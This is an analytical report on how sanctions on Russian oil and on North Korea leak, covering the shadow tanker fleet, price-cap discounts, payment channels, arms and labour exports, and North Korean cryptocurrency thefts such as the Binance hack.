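By March 2023 the discount was $32 wider than in January 2022. Kilian and colleagues attribute about $15 of this to the longer voyage to India and $17 to the bargaining power of India, one of the few buyers left that could take such quantities. They attribute almost none of it to the cap. While Urals sold below $60, any tanker could carry it with Western insurance, so the cap changed nothing. When Urals rose above $60 in mid-2023, exporters found enough tankers that needed no Western services, or used Western services in breach of the rules. FREE Network's *The Case for a Transport Ban on Russian Oil*, a brief by economists who want a tougher measure, attributes more of the large early discounts to the cap, but agrees that it soon lost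 most of its effect.

The tankers that replaced Western-insured ones, known as the shadow fleet, are mostly old and often have obscure owners. Russia's state shipping company, Sovcomflot, controlled about 30% of them in 2023, and owners in other countries ran the rest. The price cap had created a business opportunity for anyone with an ageing ship. By September 2025, Urals crude had traded above $60 a barrel on 75% of trading days since the cap began, according to a Reuters calculation in BOE Report (2025).

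### Listing ships and lowering the cap

Governments then targeted the ships. In January 2025 the United States listed 183 vessels along with two large Russian producers. The share of crude tankers leaving Russia with Western insurance rose from 15% just before the listings to about 35% by October, so the listings pushed some of the trade back to ships that obeyed the price cap, at least on paper. The FREE Network brief suggests that many of these ships had false price documents.

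The effect on the discount did not last the year. Reuters put the discount at under $5 in August 2025, the smallest of the war. At Russian ports it was still $12 in September, but the two figures probably measure the price at different points on the journey.

Western countries and Ukraine had listed 859 ships by April 2026, according to the *Sanctions Monitoring Report* (2026) of Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. Listed ships can still find work. In October 2026, listed tankers carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil, according to CREA data reported in Gândul's *Veniturile Rusiei din petrol și gaze au atins cel mai mare nivel* (2026). That share does not measure how much evasion has grown, because it rises whenever a government lists another ship already in the trade. Owners have also become less concerned with disguise. In October 2026, 62 tankers flying the Russian flag delivered 47% of the shadow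 fleet's oil, up from 20 tankers and 6% a year earlier.

The EU cut the price cap to $47.60 a barrel in September 2025, and the EU and Britain cut it to $44.10 in February 2026. The United States kept its cap at $60. Urals crude averaged $69.90 in August 2026, according to CREA's *August 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden and Levi, 2026).

Researchers disagree about whether a lower cap would help. CREA calculates that a $30 cap would have cut Russia's seaborne revenue by 25% in October 2026. *The Dynamics of Evasion* (Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a model in which the shadow fleet grows over time. In the model, a lower cap leads Russia to ship less oil on Western-serviced tankers, which raises the world price and therefore the profit on every barrel the shadow fleet carries. CREA's estimate probably holds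 the world price fixed, which would be the main reason the two results differ.

### Rosneft and Lukoil

On 22 October 2025 the United States listed Rosneft and Lukoil, which produce about half of Russia's oil. Any company in the world that dealt with them after 21 November risked American penalties (BOFIT, *New sanctions reduce export price of Russian oil*, 2025). Traders expected the wider discounts on Russian oil to last two months at most, as they had after earlier rounds. Adaptation had begun before the listing. Three exporters that entered the market in May were moving about a million barrels a day in October (Baird Maritime, *IEA reports deepening slide in Russia's oil export earnings*, 2025). The IEA, or International Energy Agency, advises oil-importing countries.

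The discount lasted much longer than the traders expected. The table takes prices at Baltic ports from *Chaos is a blessing* (Rudnik, 2026), an analysis from a Polish state research centre. Later figures come from Wickenden and Levi, Interfax's *Российская нефть в ноябре дешевеет на всех направлениях* (2026) and Kommersant's *Конкуренция разогнала дисконты* (2026). The October price is CREA's, from Daily Excelsior's *India's Russian oil imports touch record EUR 6.4 billion in October* (2026).

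| Date | Time since the listing | Urals price | Discount | Discount as share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | One month before | $57 | $12 | 18% |
| 26 November 2025 | One month | $41 | $24 | 37% |
| 28 January 2026 | Three months | $43 | $28 | 40% |
| 25 February 2026 | Four months | $41 | $30 | 42% |
| 11 March 2026 | Nearly five months | $62 | $30 | 32% |
| August 2026 | Ten months | $70 | $22 | 24% |
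| October 2026 | Twelve months | $102 | $24 | 19% |
| 1–6 November 2026 | Just over twelve months | $66 | $31 | 32% |

The effect on export volumes is less clear. S&P Global's *Sanctions slash Russian crude exports, products stay under pressure in November* (2025) reports a 17% fall in crude exports that month. Raghunandan and Katinas (2025), in CREA's *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, found a fall of only 3% in seaborne crude. Unsold cargoes may explain part of the difference: nearly half the oil that tankers loaded for Asia that month had no declared destination, according to Re:Russia. *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports that seaborne exports of crude and refined products rebounded by 15% in December, but revenue rose only slightly, to $11.4 billion, because prices had dropped sharply. Russia had found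 ships and buyers again within weeks.

Export volume did not fully recover either. Rudnik's three-month average of crude exports fell by 15%, from 5.39 million barrels a day in October 2025 to 4.60 million in February 2026. Some of the fall may be seasonal, since the average was 4.63 million in February 2025. The clearest change was in India, which cut its purchases by nearly 70% over the year to February, to about 650,000 barrels a day, and China bought some of the oil that India no longer took.

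Market conditions help explain why this round lasted longer than earlier ones. Oil was plentiful and cheap in late 2025, Saudi Arabia and others were ready to replace Russian supplies, and India was negotiating trade agreements with both Washington and Brussels. Rudnik concludes that the sanctions worked because governments coordinated them under these conditions.

### War, waivers and drones

Nobody will know how long the discount would have lasted in a calm market. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz cut off much of the Gulf's oil. The price on which Russia taxes its oil more than doubled, from about $45 in February to $95 in April. It then fell to $59 in July and rose to $101 in October, according to Interfax.

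Almost all of Russia's gain came from this price shock. Its oil exports earned $21.2 billion in October 2026, about 65% more than a year earlier, according to IEA figures reported in Világgazdaság's *Oroszország olajexport-bevételei május óta a legmagasabb szintre emelkedtek* (2026). Crude export volumes rose 4%, but refined product exports fell by a third, so total volume fell about 8%, from 7.4 to 6.8 million barrels a day. Average earnings per barrel rose from roughly $57 to $100.

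The shock also led governments to loosen their controls. In March Washington let Indian refiners buy Russian oil that was already at sea, then authorised transactions in any Russian oil loaded by 12 March. In May Britain exempted diesel and jet fuel refined from Russian crude until January 2027. In October President Trump announced a deal for Russian diesel and suspended a law that allowed tariffs on countries buying Russian energy, according to Babel's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on tanker data. These waivers made Russian oil easier to sell when buyers were already desperate for it, so it is impossible to isolate their effect.

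Ukrainian drone attacks affected crude export volumes in two opposite ways. Attacks on ports cut exports. In August, loadings at the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk fell by 58% from July and stopped for nine days. Attacks on refineries can raise crude exports, because Russia ships abroad the oil it cannot refine at home, so a rise in exports can result from war damage that costs Russia money.

*Assessing the impacts of oil sanctions on Russia* (Spiro, Wachtmeister and Gars, 2025) divides the discount on Russian oil into a buyer's discount, which lowers the delivered price, and the cost of transport, which lowers what Russia receives at its own port. In October 2026 Urals delivered to India cost $1.74 a barrel more than the benchmark, while at the Baltic port of Primorsk it sold for $23.65 less. Transport therefore accounted for the whole gap, at about $25 a barrel, and Indian refiners no longer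 asked to be compensated for the risk of dealing with Russia. Traders blamed scarce tankers and the danger of attack in the Black Sea and the Red Sea, according to MarineLink's *Urals Prices Fall to Lowest in Six Weeks at Russian Ports* (2026). Ship listings presumably add to the scarcity, but no one has shown by how much.

In early November, as more Gulf oil reached India, the discount at Russian ports rose to $31–33, its widest since April 2023. The delivered price in India also fell slightly below the benchmark.

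### Payments, Garantex and Grinex

The main control on payments, like the one on Rosneft and Lukoil, relied on a threat to third parties. On 22 December 2023 President Biden authorised the US Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the American banking system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's arms industry. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that industry to cover nearly every Russian company under its blocking sanctions, including the largest banks.

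In early 2024, before the Treasury had punished anyone, many banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates asked for more documents, held payments for weeks or refused them. In March, China's exports to Russia fell below their year-earlier level. Russian importers turned to smaller banks with little American business to lose, to paid intermediaries, and to deals that offset one trader's debt against another's. China's exports to Russia for all of 2024 were about $115 billion, slightly more than in 2023.

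The lasting damage to payments was probably in fees and delays. Few traders publish these, so there is no measure of the damage comparable to the Urals discount for oil. The 12% fall in China's exports to Russia in 2025 is weak evidence that the threat regained its force. In *Outcomes of Russia's Foreign Trade in 2025*, a report from Russia's Gaidar Institute, Knobel and Firanchuk (2026) show that vehicle exports halved and attribute this to a higher Russian recycling fee.

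Cryptocurrency offered another way to pay, and the exchange Garantex shows how quickly such a service can return. Garantex operated mainly from Moscow and let customers trade roubles for cryptocurrency. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022, but it stayed open for almost three more years. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web domains and servers, and Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar-linked token, froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets. US prosecutors said that Garantex had processed at least $96 billion in transactions since 2019.

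Within weeks of the seizure, Garantex customers were moving to a new exchange, Grinex. When the US Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, it said that Garantex employees had created the exchange to get around sanctions and that it had already handled billions of dollars. Some Garantex customers recovered their balances in A7A5, a rouble-backed token issued from Kyrgyzstan, which Tether cannot freeze. The seizure closed Garantex and cost its owners money, which three years of sanctions had not done, but the staff, the customers and the demand for its service remained.

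The EU responded in October 2025 with measures against Asian banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, along with Chinese refineries. OSW's *Trump's first sanctions, the EU's 19th sanctions package* (2025) describes this as a move towards the American practice of secondary sanctions.

### Decay, renewal and the cost to the coalition

Knobel and Firanchuk use Chinese customs data to calculate the total discount on Russian oil the same way each year, multiplying the gap between what China paid for Russian oil and for other oil by the volume it bought from Russia. The total was $4.4 billion in 2022, $3.9 billion in 2023, $1.5 billion in 2024 and $2.2 billion in 2025. The price gap was 3.2% in the first nine months of 2025 and widened to 8.3% in the last quarter, when the Rosneft and Lukoil sanctions took effect. The total discount therefore shrank for two years and grew again under new sanctions.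 These are import prices, so they may miss much of the extra transport cost that Russia bore.

The effect of tightening fades for the same reason in shipping and banking. Controls that threaten outsiders drive away those with the most to lose and leave the trade to those with the least, such as a provincial bank without American customers or the owner of a tanker close to scrap. The FREE Network economists propose closing European ports to any tanker that carries Russian oil. They expect even this to leave the trade to older ships, but they hope the owners would charge Russia more.

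A further control can still hurt the target, as it did in the winter of 2025–26, but how much depends on the state of the oil market and how long the target has had to adapt. Indian refiners could refuse Russian cargoes at little cost when oil was plentiful, but they resumed buying when Gulf supplies disappeared, even though Rosneft and Lukoil were still on the US sanctions list.

Coalition governments chose the price cap in 2022 to avoid an oil shock, and they granted waivers in 2026 because one had arrived. So pressure on Russia's oil is hardest to maintain when high prices are helping Russia most. CREA estimates that the Hormuz crisis added €31 billion to Russia's seaborne oil and gas revenue in six months. By comparison, Economics Observatory's *What effects have energy sanctions had on Russia's ability to wage war* puts the total cost of the energy sanctions to Russia at more than $100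 billion in export earnings since the end of 2022.

By November 2026 the allies were moving in different directions. Britain became the first country to sanction all ten of Russia's main oil producers, according to UNIAN's *Росія змушена продавати нафту з рекордними за три роки знижками* (2026). The United States was considering lifting restrictions on some blacklisted tankers so that legitimate operators could buy them (LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026)). Russia is protected because it sells something the coalition's own voters and trading partners need. An exposed actor without such a product could not count on the same relief.

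## North Korea's trade and overseas labour under sanctions

Other countries ease their controls on Russia when they run short of oil. North Korea had no export that other countries needed this much until 2023, when Russia began to need its artillery shells. It has relied on shelter, the protection that an exposed actor gets when another state tolerates its evasion or takes part in it. China and Russia have provided most of this shelter. Both voted for strict UN measures in 2017 but have since let much of the forbidden trade continue, so the case offers some evidence of how far leakage depends on the states that provide shelter.

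### The UN measures of 2006 to 2017

North Korea has been exposed since October 2006, when, after its first nuclear test, the UN Security Council declared its behaviour a threat to international peace and security and began to restrict its trade. By December 2017 the Council had adopted ten sanctions resolutions in response to six nuclear tests and repeated missile launches. The full list is in *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, that tracks violations.

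The early resolutions dealt mainly with weapons. The first banned trade in heavy arms such as tanks and missiles, and a 2016 resolution extended the embargo to all arms. That resolution also required banks everywhere to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, the arrangements through which banks settle payments for one another. North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles between 2006 and 2017.

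In 2017 the Council turned to North Korea's civilian economy. It banned exports of coal and other natural resources and capped imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year, about three litres for each of the country's roughly 26 million people. Two of that year's resolutions, including the one that set the petroleum cap, together stopped governments from issuing new work permits to North Koreans and required them to send existing North Korean workers home by 22 December 2019, as 38 North's *Beyond the Blanket Ban* (2025) explains. The Insider notes that Russia and China, either of which could have vetoed the labour measures, both voted for them.

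### Exports before and after the bans

KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, estimates North Korea's trade each year. Most of the export figures below come from The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026) and Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Exports Hit Five-Year High Last Year at $360 Million*. The 2023 figure is calculated from the growth KOTRA reported for 2024.

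| Year | Exports of goods | Share of the 2017 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,770 million | 100% |
| 2019 | $278 million | 16% |
| 2020 | $89 million | 5% |
| 2021 | $82 million | 5% |
| 2023 | $325 million | 18% |
| 2024 | $360 million | 20% |
| 2025 | $469 million | 26% |

North Korea's recorded exports fell by 84% between 2017 and 2019. Most of that drop came within about a year, since exports to China in all of 2018 were below $267 million, according to *Corea del Nord*, a country profile from ACCIÓ, the Catalan government's trade agency. The real fall was probably smaller, because smuggled coal does not appear in customs records as North Korean. UN monitors found that the country exported more coal in 2019 than in 2018 despite the ban, the Taipei Times (2020) reported.

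Exports fell further, to $82 million in 2021, largely because North Korea sealed its borders against Covid-19 in early 2020. The UN had added no new sanctions resolutions since 2017. Of the total fall of $1,688 million between 2017 and 2021, about 88% came before the pandemic and 12% after it began. The 95% fall over the whole period overstates the effect of the sanctions, since exports have recovered to more than five times the 2021 level under the same resolutions.

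North Korea's trade with China had largely recovered by 2025. Chinese customs recorded $2.73 billion in trade that year, up 25.4% from 2024 and the highest total since 2019. The Standard's *China North Korea trade recovers to near pre pandemic levels* describes that total as close to the pre-pandemic level, while media reports cited in Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) said trade had returned to that level. Trade has grown further since then, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 16, 2026* (2026) puts the April 2026 total at $325.8 million, the highest for any month in eight years.

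The pre-pandemic level is that of 2019, when the bans had already removed most of North Korea's exports. The recovery has been mainly in imports. In 2025 North Korea imported goods worth $2.66 billion, but its recorded exports were still only about a quarter of their 2017 level.

### The end of the expert panel

A UN Panel of Experts monitored the sanctions from 2009 and published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which lapsed on 30 April. MSMT argues that Russia wanted to prevent scrutiny of its own arms purchases from North Korea. MSMT's members are not neutral, but the timing supports their claim, since the panel had already begun to investigate those shipments and described them in its last report.

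The sanctions still bind every UN member and have no expiry date, so Russia cannot end them alone. The panel's mandate had to be renewed, so a single veto was enough to end it. The UN's other oversight of the sanctions has weakened too. In August 2026 the Council's sanctions committee on North Korea had no chair because members could not agree on how to share out committee chairs, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

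Eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to continue the work of the UN Panel of Experts. It published a report on arms in May 2025, one on cyber theft and remote workers in October 2025, and one on overseas labour in September 2026. Much of its evidence comes from member governments, and outsiders cannot check it. Some Security Council members also think the MSMT lacks the authority of a UN body. North Korea calls it illegal and says its workers abroad are part of legitimate economic ties (The Korea Times, *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*, 2026).

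Governments also still monitor the sea themselves. New Zealand's navy recently completed a three-month deployment in support of the sanctions, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance*. In October 2026, eleven states and the EU promised to keep enforcing the resolutions and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activity and overseas workers. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) quotes North Korea's reply that pressure would not work.

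### Fuel and arms

According to the UN panel, deliveries of refined petroleum exceeded the cap every year from 2018. In 2024 two governments reported supplying about 300,000 barrels, 60% of the cap. But researchers at the Open Source Centre and the BBC counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to one Russian oil terminal between March and October that year. They estimated that the ships had carried more than a million barrels, twice the cap and over three times the reported amount. The researchers inferred the cargoes from satellite images, so the amount is uncertain, but the tankers would have exceeded the cap unless they averaged less than 12,000 barrels a visit, about half the estimate.

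Russia's need for ammunition changed what North Korea could offer in return for such help. One MSMT government estimates that Russian ships carried up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets out of North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre estimates 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025, or 2.5 to 3.5 million a year. This estimate covers fewer types of ammunition, which may explain part of the gap. Even by the lower estimate, millions of rounds got past a total embargo.

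In exchange, according to MSMT, Russia supplied air defence systems, jamming equipment and battlefield data that improved the guidance of North Korea's missiles. It also opened rouble accounts at a bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia, for two North Korean banks under UN sanctions. Russia had little reason to fear punishment because the coalition had already sanctioned it heavily, and those controls had helped make it a customer for North Korea.

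North Korea also kept buying foreign parts. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that examines captured weapons, found recently made foreign components in North Korean missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine. The group also found that the missiles were fired soon after they were made, so old stocks are unlikely to explain all of these parts.

Sea traffic with Russia has been irregular. In September 2026 a likely Russian cargo ship docked at Rason, a port central to the arms trade, for the first time since May (Sokolin, 2026, *Likely Russian ship docks in North Korea’s Rason port for first time*). The pause could mean that Russia needed fewer shells or that the trade had moved to rail, which already carried many of the missiles.

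### Do more recorded voyages mean more leakage?

A June 2026 study by the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights (NKHR), a group in Seoul, and Data Desk, a British research firm, suggests that forbidden shipping has grown sharply. It combined satellite images of five North Korean ports with the location signals that ships broadcast. Foreign port calls by sanctioned ships rose from 4 in 2019 to 25 in 2025, although the fleet hardly grew, according to Lloyd's List's *North Korea’s sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark*. Suspected ship-to-ship transfers of cargo at sea reached 91 in 2025, the most in eleven years. Satellite sightings of large ships in the five ports rose from 783 to 3,756.

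Some of this increase could come from better observation or from crews making less effort to hide. Tracking data records a port call only if the ship broadcasts its position, and only 14–33% of the vessels visible in satellite images appeared in that data, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's port activity jumps fivefold since 2019, suggesting illicit coal trade* (2026). If the share of ships broadcasting had risen from 14% to 33%, recorded calls would have increased 2.4 times with no extra voyages. Crews that no longer fear a UN listing have less reason to switch off their signals, so the end of the panel could have made the trade more visible as well as larger. A 2.4-fold rise is still well short of the sixfold increase in port calls, from 4 to 25, although those counts are small.

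The satellite count does not depend on the signals, but it also rises when satellites take more pictures or ships wait longer at anchor. It includes ships carrying lawful cargo too, although lawful trade is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise, because recorded trade with China was worth about as much in 2025 as in 2019. Forbidden traffic most likely did grow, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

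NKHR blames the growth on the loss of the panel, but the leakage began before that. *Photos capture North Korea ships sanctions busting in Chinese waters* (Nichols) describes the panel's photographs from October 2019, which show eight North Korean ships, several loaded with coal, anchored off the Chinese port of Ningbo-Zhoushan. When the panel asked China about a Chinese-flagged tanker that had delivered fuel to North Korea, China questioned the accuracy of the information. The panel could publish its findings but depended on governments to act on them.

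South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025, some of it probably disguised as Russian, and NKHR calls that figure a "bare minimum", according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*. North Korea usually earns $200–400 million a year from selling coal and iron ore to China, according to a US official cited in MarineLink's *US Wants Sanctions on Seven Vessels Over North Korea Exports* (2025). Adding this income to the exports that KOTRA recorded in 2025 gives $670–870 million, or 38–49% of the 2017 level. This is the closest figure to a leakage rate for North Korea's goods exports, but it leaves out arms, which have no public price, and assumes that without the bans North Korea would still be exporting as much as in 2017.

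The study also found that Chinese-flagged ships had largely replaced vessels flying the flags of unrelated countries, which NKHR takes as a sign that direct Chinese involvement has become normal (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean illicit coal exports rising due to lax sanctions monitoring*). Russia may also be helping with the coal trade. In autumn 2026, at least 13 North Korean ships, some under sanctions, sailed near a coal terminal in Russia's Far East. Sokolin (2026, *Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme*) thinks this probably points to an operation to conceal coal exports or other shipments.

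North Korea has also renewed its fleet despite a 2016 UN ban on acquiring ships. Of the ships active under its flag in 2024, it bought 81 after the ban, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea accelerates illegal ship acquisitions to evade sanctions, replacing older fleet*. Most of the 81 had previously sailed under the Chinese flag. North Korea added three to six ships a year between 2018 and 2021, then 15 in 2022 and 26 in 2023. The ban did not change over this period, so the pandemic and the attitude of the sellers' governments more likely explain the increase.

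A country that enforces the sanctions can still stop a voyage. Cambodia seized three ships carrying North Korean cargo, according to a US government memorandum described in *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (Kim, 2026). Washington had been pressing Cambodia to enforce the sanctions more strictly, but it has much less influence over Chinese and Russian ports.

### Workers abroad

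The 2017 resolutions were meant to end North Korea's export of labour by the end of 2019. The UN panel's last report, in March 2024, estimated that more than 100,000 North Koreans still worked in about 40 countries and earned some $500 million a year, not counting IT workers. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates 35,600 to 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, with earnings of $450–800 million in 2025. Press reports of "around 100,000" workers use a figure near the top of this range.

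The two counts may use different methods, so the apparent fall from 40 countries to 17 is only suggestive. It would fit with most governments sending workers home and the trade concentrating in the countries that let it continue. MSMT places 20,000–70,000 workers in China and 15,000–30,000 in Russia. Some of those in Russia build military drones at factories in Alabuga, in the republic of Tatarstan, and MSMT accuses the Russian government of disguising labourers as students by giving them student visas. At an average wage of $7,500 a year, the workers in Russia would earn $113–225 million, about a quarter of the estimated total, so most of the money must come from elsewhere, chiefly China.

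China shows how quickly a host country can change the flow of North Korean workers. It sent home 10,000–20,000 between 2023 and 2025, then let in about 10,000 new ones between January 2025 and January 2026, though the UN rules had not changed. The new workers arrived as relations between the two governments were improving, but MSMT does not say that this was the cause.

### IT workers under false names

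North Korea also earns money from software developers and other IT workers who take remote jobs with foreign companies under invented or borrowed identities. One worker had at least 12 identities in Europe and the United States and used some as references for others. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that in early 2025 there were 1,000–1,500 such workers in China, 150–300 in Russia, a few dozen in other countries and 450–1,200 in North Korea itself. The UN panel's 2023 estimate was higher, at 3,000–10,000 abroad.

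MSMT estimates that all IT workers together earned $350–800 million in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with its own headcount of 1,450 to 3,200. If each worker earned $10,000 a month, MSMT's average for those abroad, the total would be $174–384 million, barely reaching the bottom of the range. MSMT calls its headcount conservative, so it may have missed many workers. The best earners can also make $100,000 a month, and a few of them would raise the total considerably. Alternatively, the earnings estimate may be too high.

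Most of the teams that MSMT counted were in China, where they have banks, local helpers and more reliable internet access, although in principle this work needs no port, border crossing or friendly customs officer. Teams in North Korea rely more on foreigners to find jobs and move money, which makes them easier to disrupt. Helpers in the United States, Japan, Ukraine and elsewhere have got workers past identity checks, set up their remote access and passed on their pay. So this income, too, depends on shelter abroad, and on private accomplices in countries that enforce the sanctions.

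Governments told China about four of these teams in 2024, and MSMT has seen no sign that China acted on the information. However, China sent home groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers that year, including some IT workers, so it tolerates the trade but sets its own limits on it.

38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* praises the MSMT report's detail but criticises it for treating the workers as an extension of North Korea's hackers, when the main purpose of many may be to earn steady wages. The assessment also notes that the report describes many payment methods without showing how they connect, so governments cannot tell which intermediaries matter most or which North Korea could easily replace.

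### How North Korea pays for its imports

North Korea's recorded exports paid for less than a fifth of its imports in 2025, leaving a gap of $2.19 billion. Estimates of its hidden income are large enough to cover much of that gap.

| Source of income | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and iron ore sold to China | $200–400 million | A typical year |
| Overseas labourers | $450–800 million | 2025 |
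| IT workers | $350–800 million | 2024 |
| Total | $1.0–2.0 billion | |

The total would cover 46–91% of the gap. It may count some IT workers twice, and the workers and their helpers keep part of the money. The estimates also come from governments that want stricter enforcement. Stolen cryptocurrency, which MSMT valued at at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, could more than cover the rest of the gap if North Korea managed to spend it.

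The weapons programme that prompted the sanctions has continued. In April 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimated the arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads and reported the likely construction of another uranium enrichment plant. Twenty years after its exposure, North Korea is strong evidence that controls do not always stop a determined state from getting what it most wants.

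Sanctions have hurt North Korea badly, but much of the harm has fallen on people with no say in the weapons programme. In 2025 the country imported only about $100 of goods per person. Sanctions explain only part of this low figure, because the country was poor before 2006 and its leaders chose to spend heavily on arms. According to MSMT, the state takes 80–90% of what labourers abroad earn. Workers interviewed for Global Rights Compliance's *A Day in the Life of a DPRK State-sponsored Labourer* reported receiving about $10 a month, and some worked 364 days a year. NKHR found that the 2017 export bans had strengthened the defence ministry's hold on the coal trade, because no other North Korean institution could organise such large shipments in secret.

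South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korea's economy grew 3.1% in 2023 and 3.7% in 2024, the fastest growth in eight years, according to ABC Color's *El comercio de carbón de Corea del Norte se intensifica* (2026). In those years, North Korea reopened to trade and began to arm Russia.

The other drawback for North Korea is its dependence on China. Asia Business Daily's *Last Year North Korea's Trade Volume 3.8 Trillion Won* puts China's share of the country's trade above 98% in 2023, the highest since Kim Jong Un took power in 2011. DW cites an estimate of up to 95%. Both figures probably understate Russia's part, because trade statistics omit shells and unreported fuel. China is valuable as a host because it shares a long border with North Korea, dominates its supply of food and fuel, and has its own political reasons to keep the government in place. These advantages have little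 to do with North Korea's skill at evasion. An exposed actor without such a neighbour would have to find another host and offer it something, as North Korea did with shells when Russia ran short of them.

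## Stolen cryptocurrency: taking it, keeping it and spending it

Unlike a sanctioned buyer, North Korea's cryptocurrency thieves do not need anyone to agree to sell to them. But after stealing the money, they have to hold it while others try to freeze it, then convert it into something that a supplier of fuel or machine parts will accept. Exposure has done little to prevent the thefts. It has made some kinds of token much harder to hold and may have slowed conversion, although outsiders know very little about how much usable money North Korea ends up with.

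### What a freeze requires

A blockchain is a public ledger of who holds which tokens, with identical copies on many computers. Each holding is recorded under an address, which works like an account number. Anyone with the secret key to an address can move its tokens. Because the ledger is public, investigators can follow stolen tokens from one address to the next, even when they don't know who controls the addresses.

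Whether anyone can freeze stolen tokens depends mainly on the type of token. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and promises to redeem, usually for one dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the stablecoins USDT and USDC, can block any address that holds their tokens, much as a bank freezes an account. Bitcoin and ether, the main token of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer. An exchange can freeze bitcoin that a customer has deposited with it, but nobody can block bitcoin at an address that the thief controls.

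Tracing stolen cryptocurrency is much easier than stopping its movement. On 31 October 2026, two days after thieves took more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance, the FBI published 628 addresses linked to the theft and urged cryptocurrency services to block them, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI's appeal included THORChain, a service where people can swap one cryptocurrency for another without an identity check. By late November, more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through THORChain, though this figure may count some funds twice, according to Howcroft's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*.

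Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain, argued that criminals would find somewhere else to exchange their money if it closed. The service earned up to $1 million in fees from the launderers, which gives him a reason to argue this. Customers of the Russian exchange Garantex did find a replacement within weeks, but a replacement for THORChain would also need enough other users to absorb hundreds of millions of dollars in swaps. Another co-founder wrote that moving the money was not laundering if people could track where it went. The thieves still had the money even though investigators could track it.

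### Stealing: a known culprit and a growing take

North Korean hackers stole about $2.0 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and $7.4 billion in 2026 up to 30 October, according to TRM Labs, an American firm that traces cryptocurrency for governments and companies. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* covers 100 thefts since 2017. The five largest account for $9.1 billion of the total, and the other 95 averaged about $39 million each.

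One theft made up most of the total in both 2025 and 2026. The exchange Bybit lost about $1.46 billion in February 2025, and Binance lost about $6.36 billion on 29 October 2026. Without these two, the total was roughly $0.5 billion in 2025 and $1.0 billion in the first ten months of 2026. That is still a doubling, but a few other large thefts could account for it. TRM Labs puts North Korea's share of the value of all cryptocurrency thefts at 85% for 2026, up from 7% in 2020. Leaving out Binance would lower the 2026 share to about 44%.

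Other estimates of North Korea's thefts differ. TRM Labs' figures imply a total of $5.4 billion for 2017 to 2025, while Chainalysis put the total by the end of 2025 at $6.75 billion, a quarter more. A third firm, Elliptic, had linked more than $2 billion to North Korea by early October 2025, compared with MSMT's figure of at least $1.65 billion for the first nine months of that year. Each firm has to judge which thefts were North Korean, and the value of the stolen tokens depends on the day they are priced. The firms' estimates for Binance are much closer, from $6.3 billion to $6.43 billion.

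All three firms sell tracing, so they benefit from large theft totals and from the belief that they can trace stolen funds. This commercial interest matters least for the transfers, which rivals and volunteers can check on the public ledger. Attribution is harder to check. TRM Labs and Chainalysis blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within a day, and the FBI then named the same group, which it calls TraderTraitor. North Korea denies involvement.

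North Korea's hackers had been exposed long before. The US Treasury announced sanctions on several of the country's hacking groups in 2019, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the Bybit theft, as Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026) recounts. By October 2026 every large exchange had reason to expect an attack from this group, but the largest exchange still lost almost as much as all of North Korea's earlier victims had lost in total since 2017, by TRM Labs' count.

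The organisation behind the Binance attack had been publicly known for years, so the exchanges knew who the enemy was, but the attackers still hid their individual approaches. According to Elliptic, the attack was a series of intrusions. Infobae's *Hackers norcoreanos usan plataformas cripto poco conocidas* (2026) reports that an engineer installed a tampered copy of an AI programming tool in June and that attackers posed as recruiters in September. Binance first suspected a single hacked laptop and later found further breaches. The operation therefore had to stay secret for about five months.

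This also explains why identifying a thief publicly gives less protection than identifying a forbidden buyer. A supplier with a list of sanctioned companies can refuse their orders, but an engineer contacted by a fake recruiter doesn't know that North Korea is involved. The same disguise helps the country's IT workers, who pose as job applicants.

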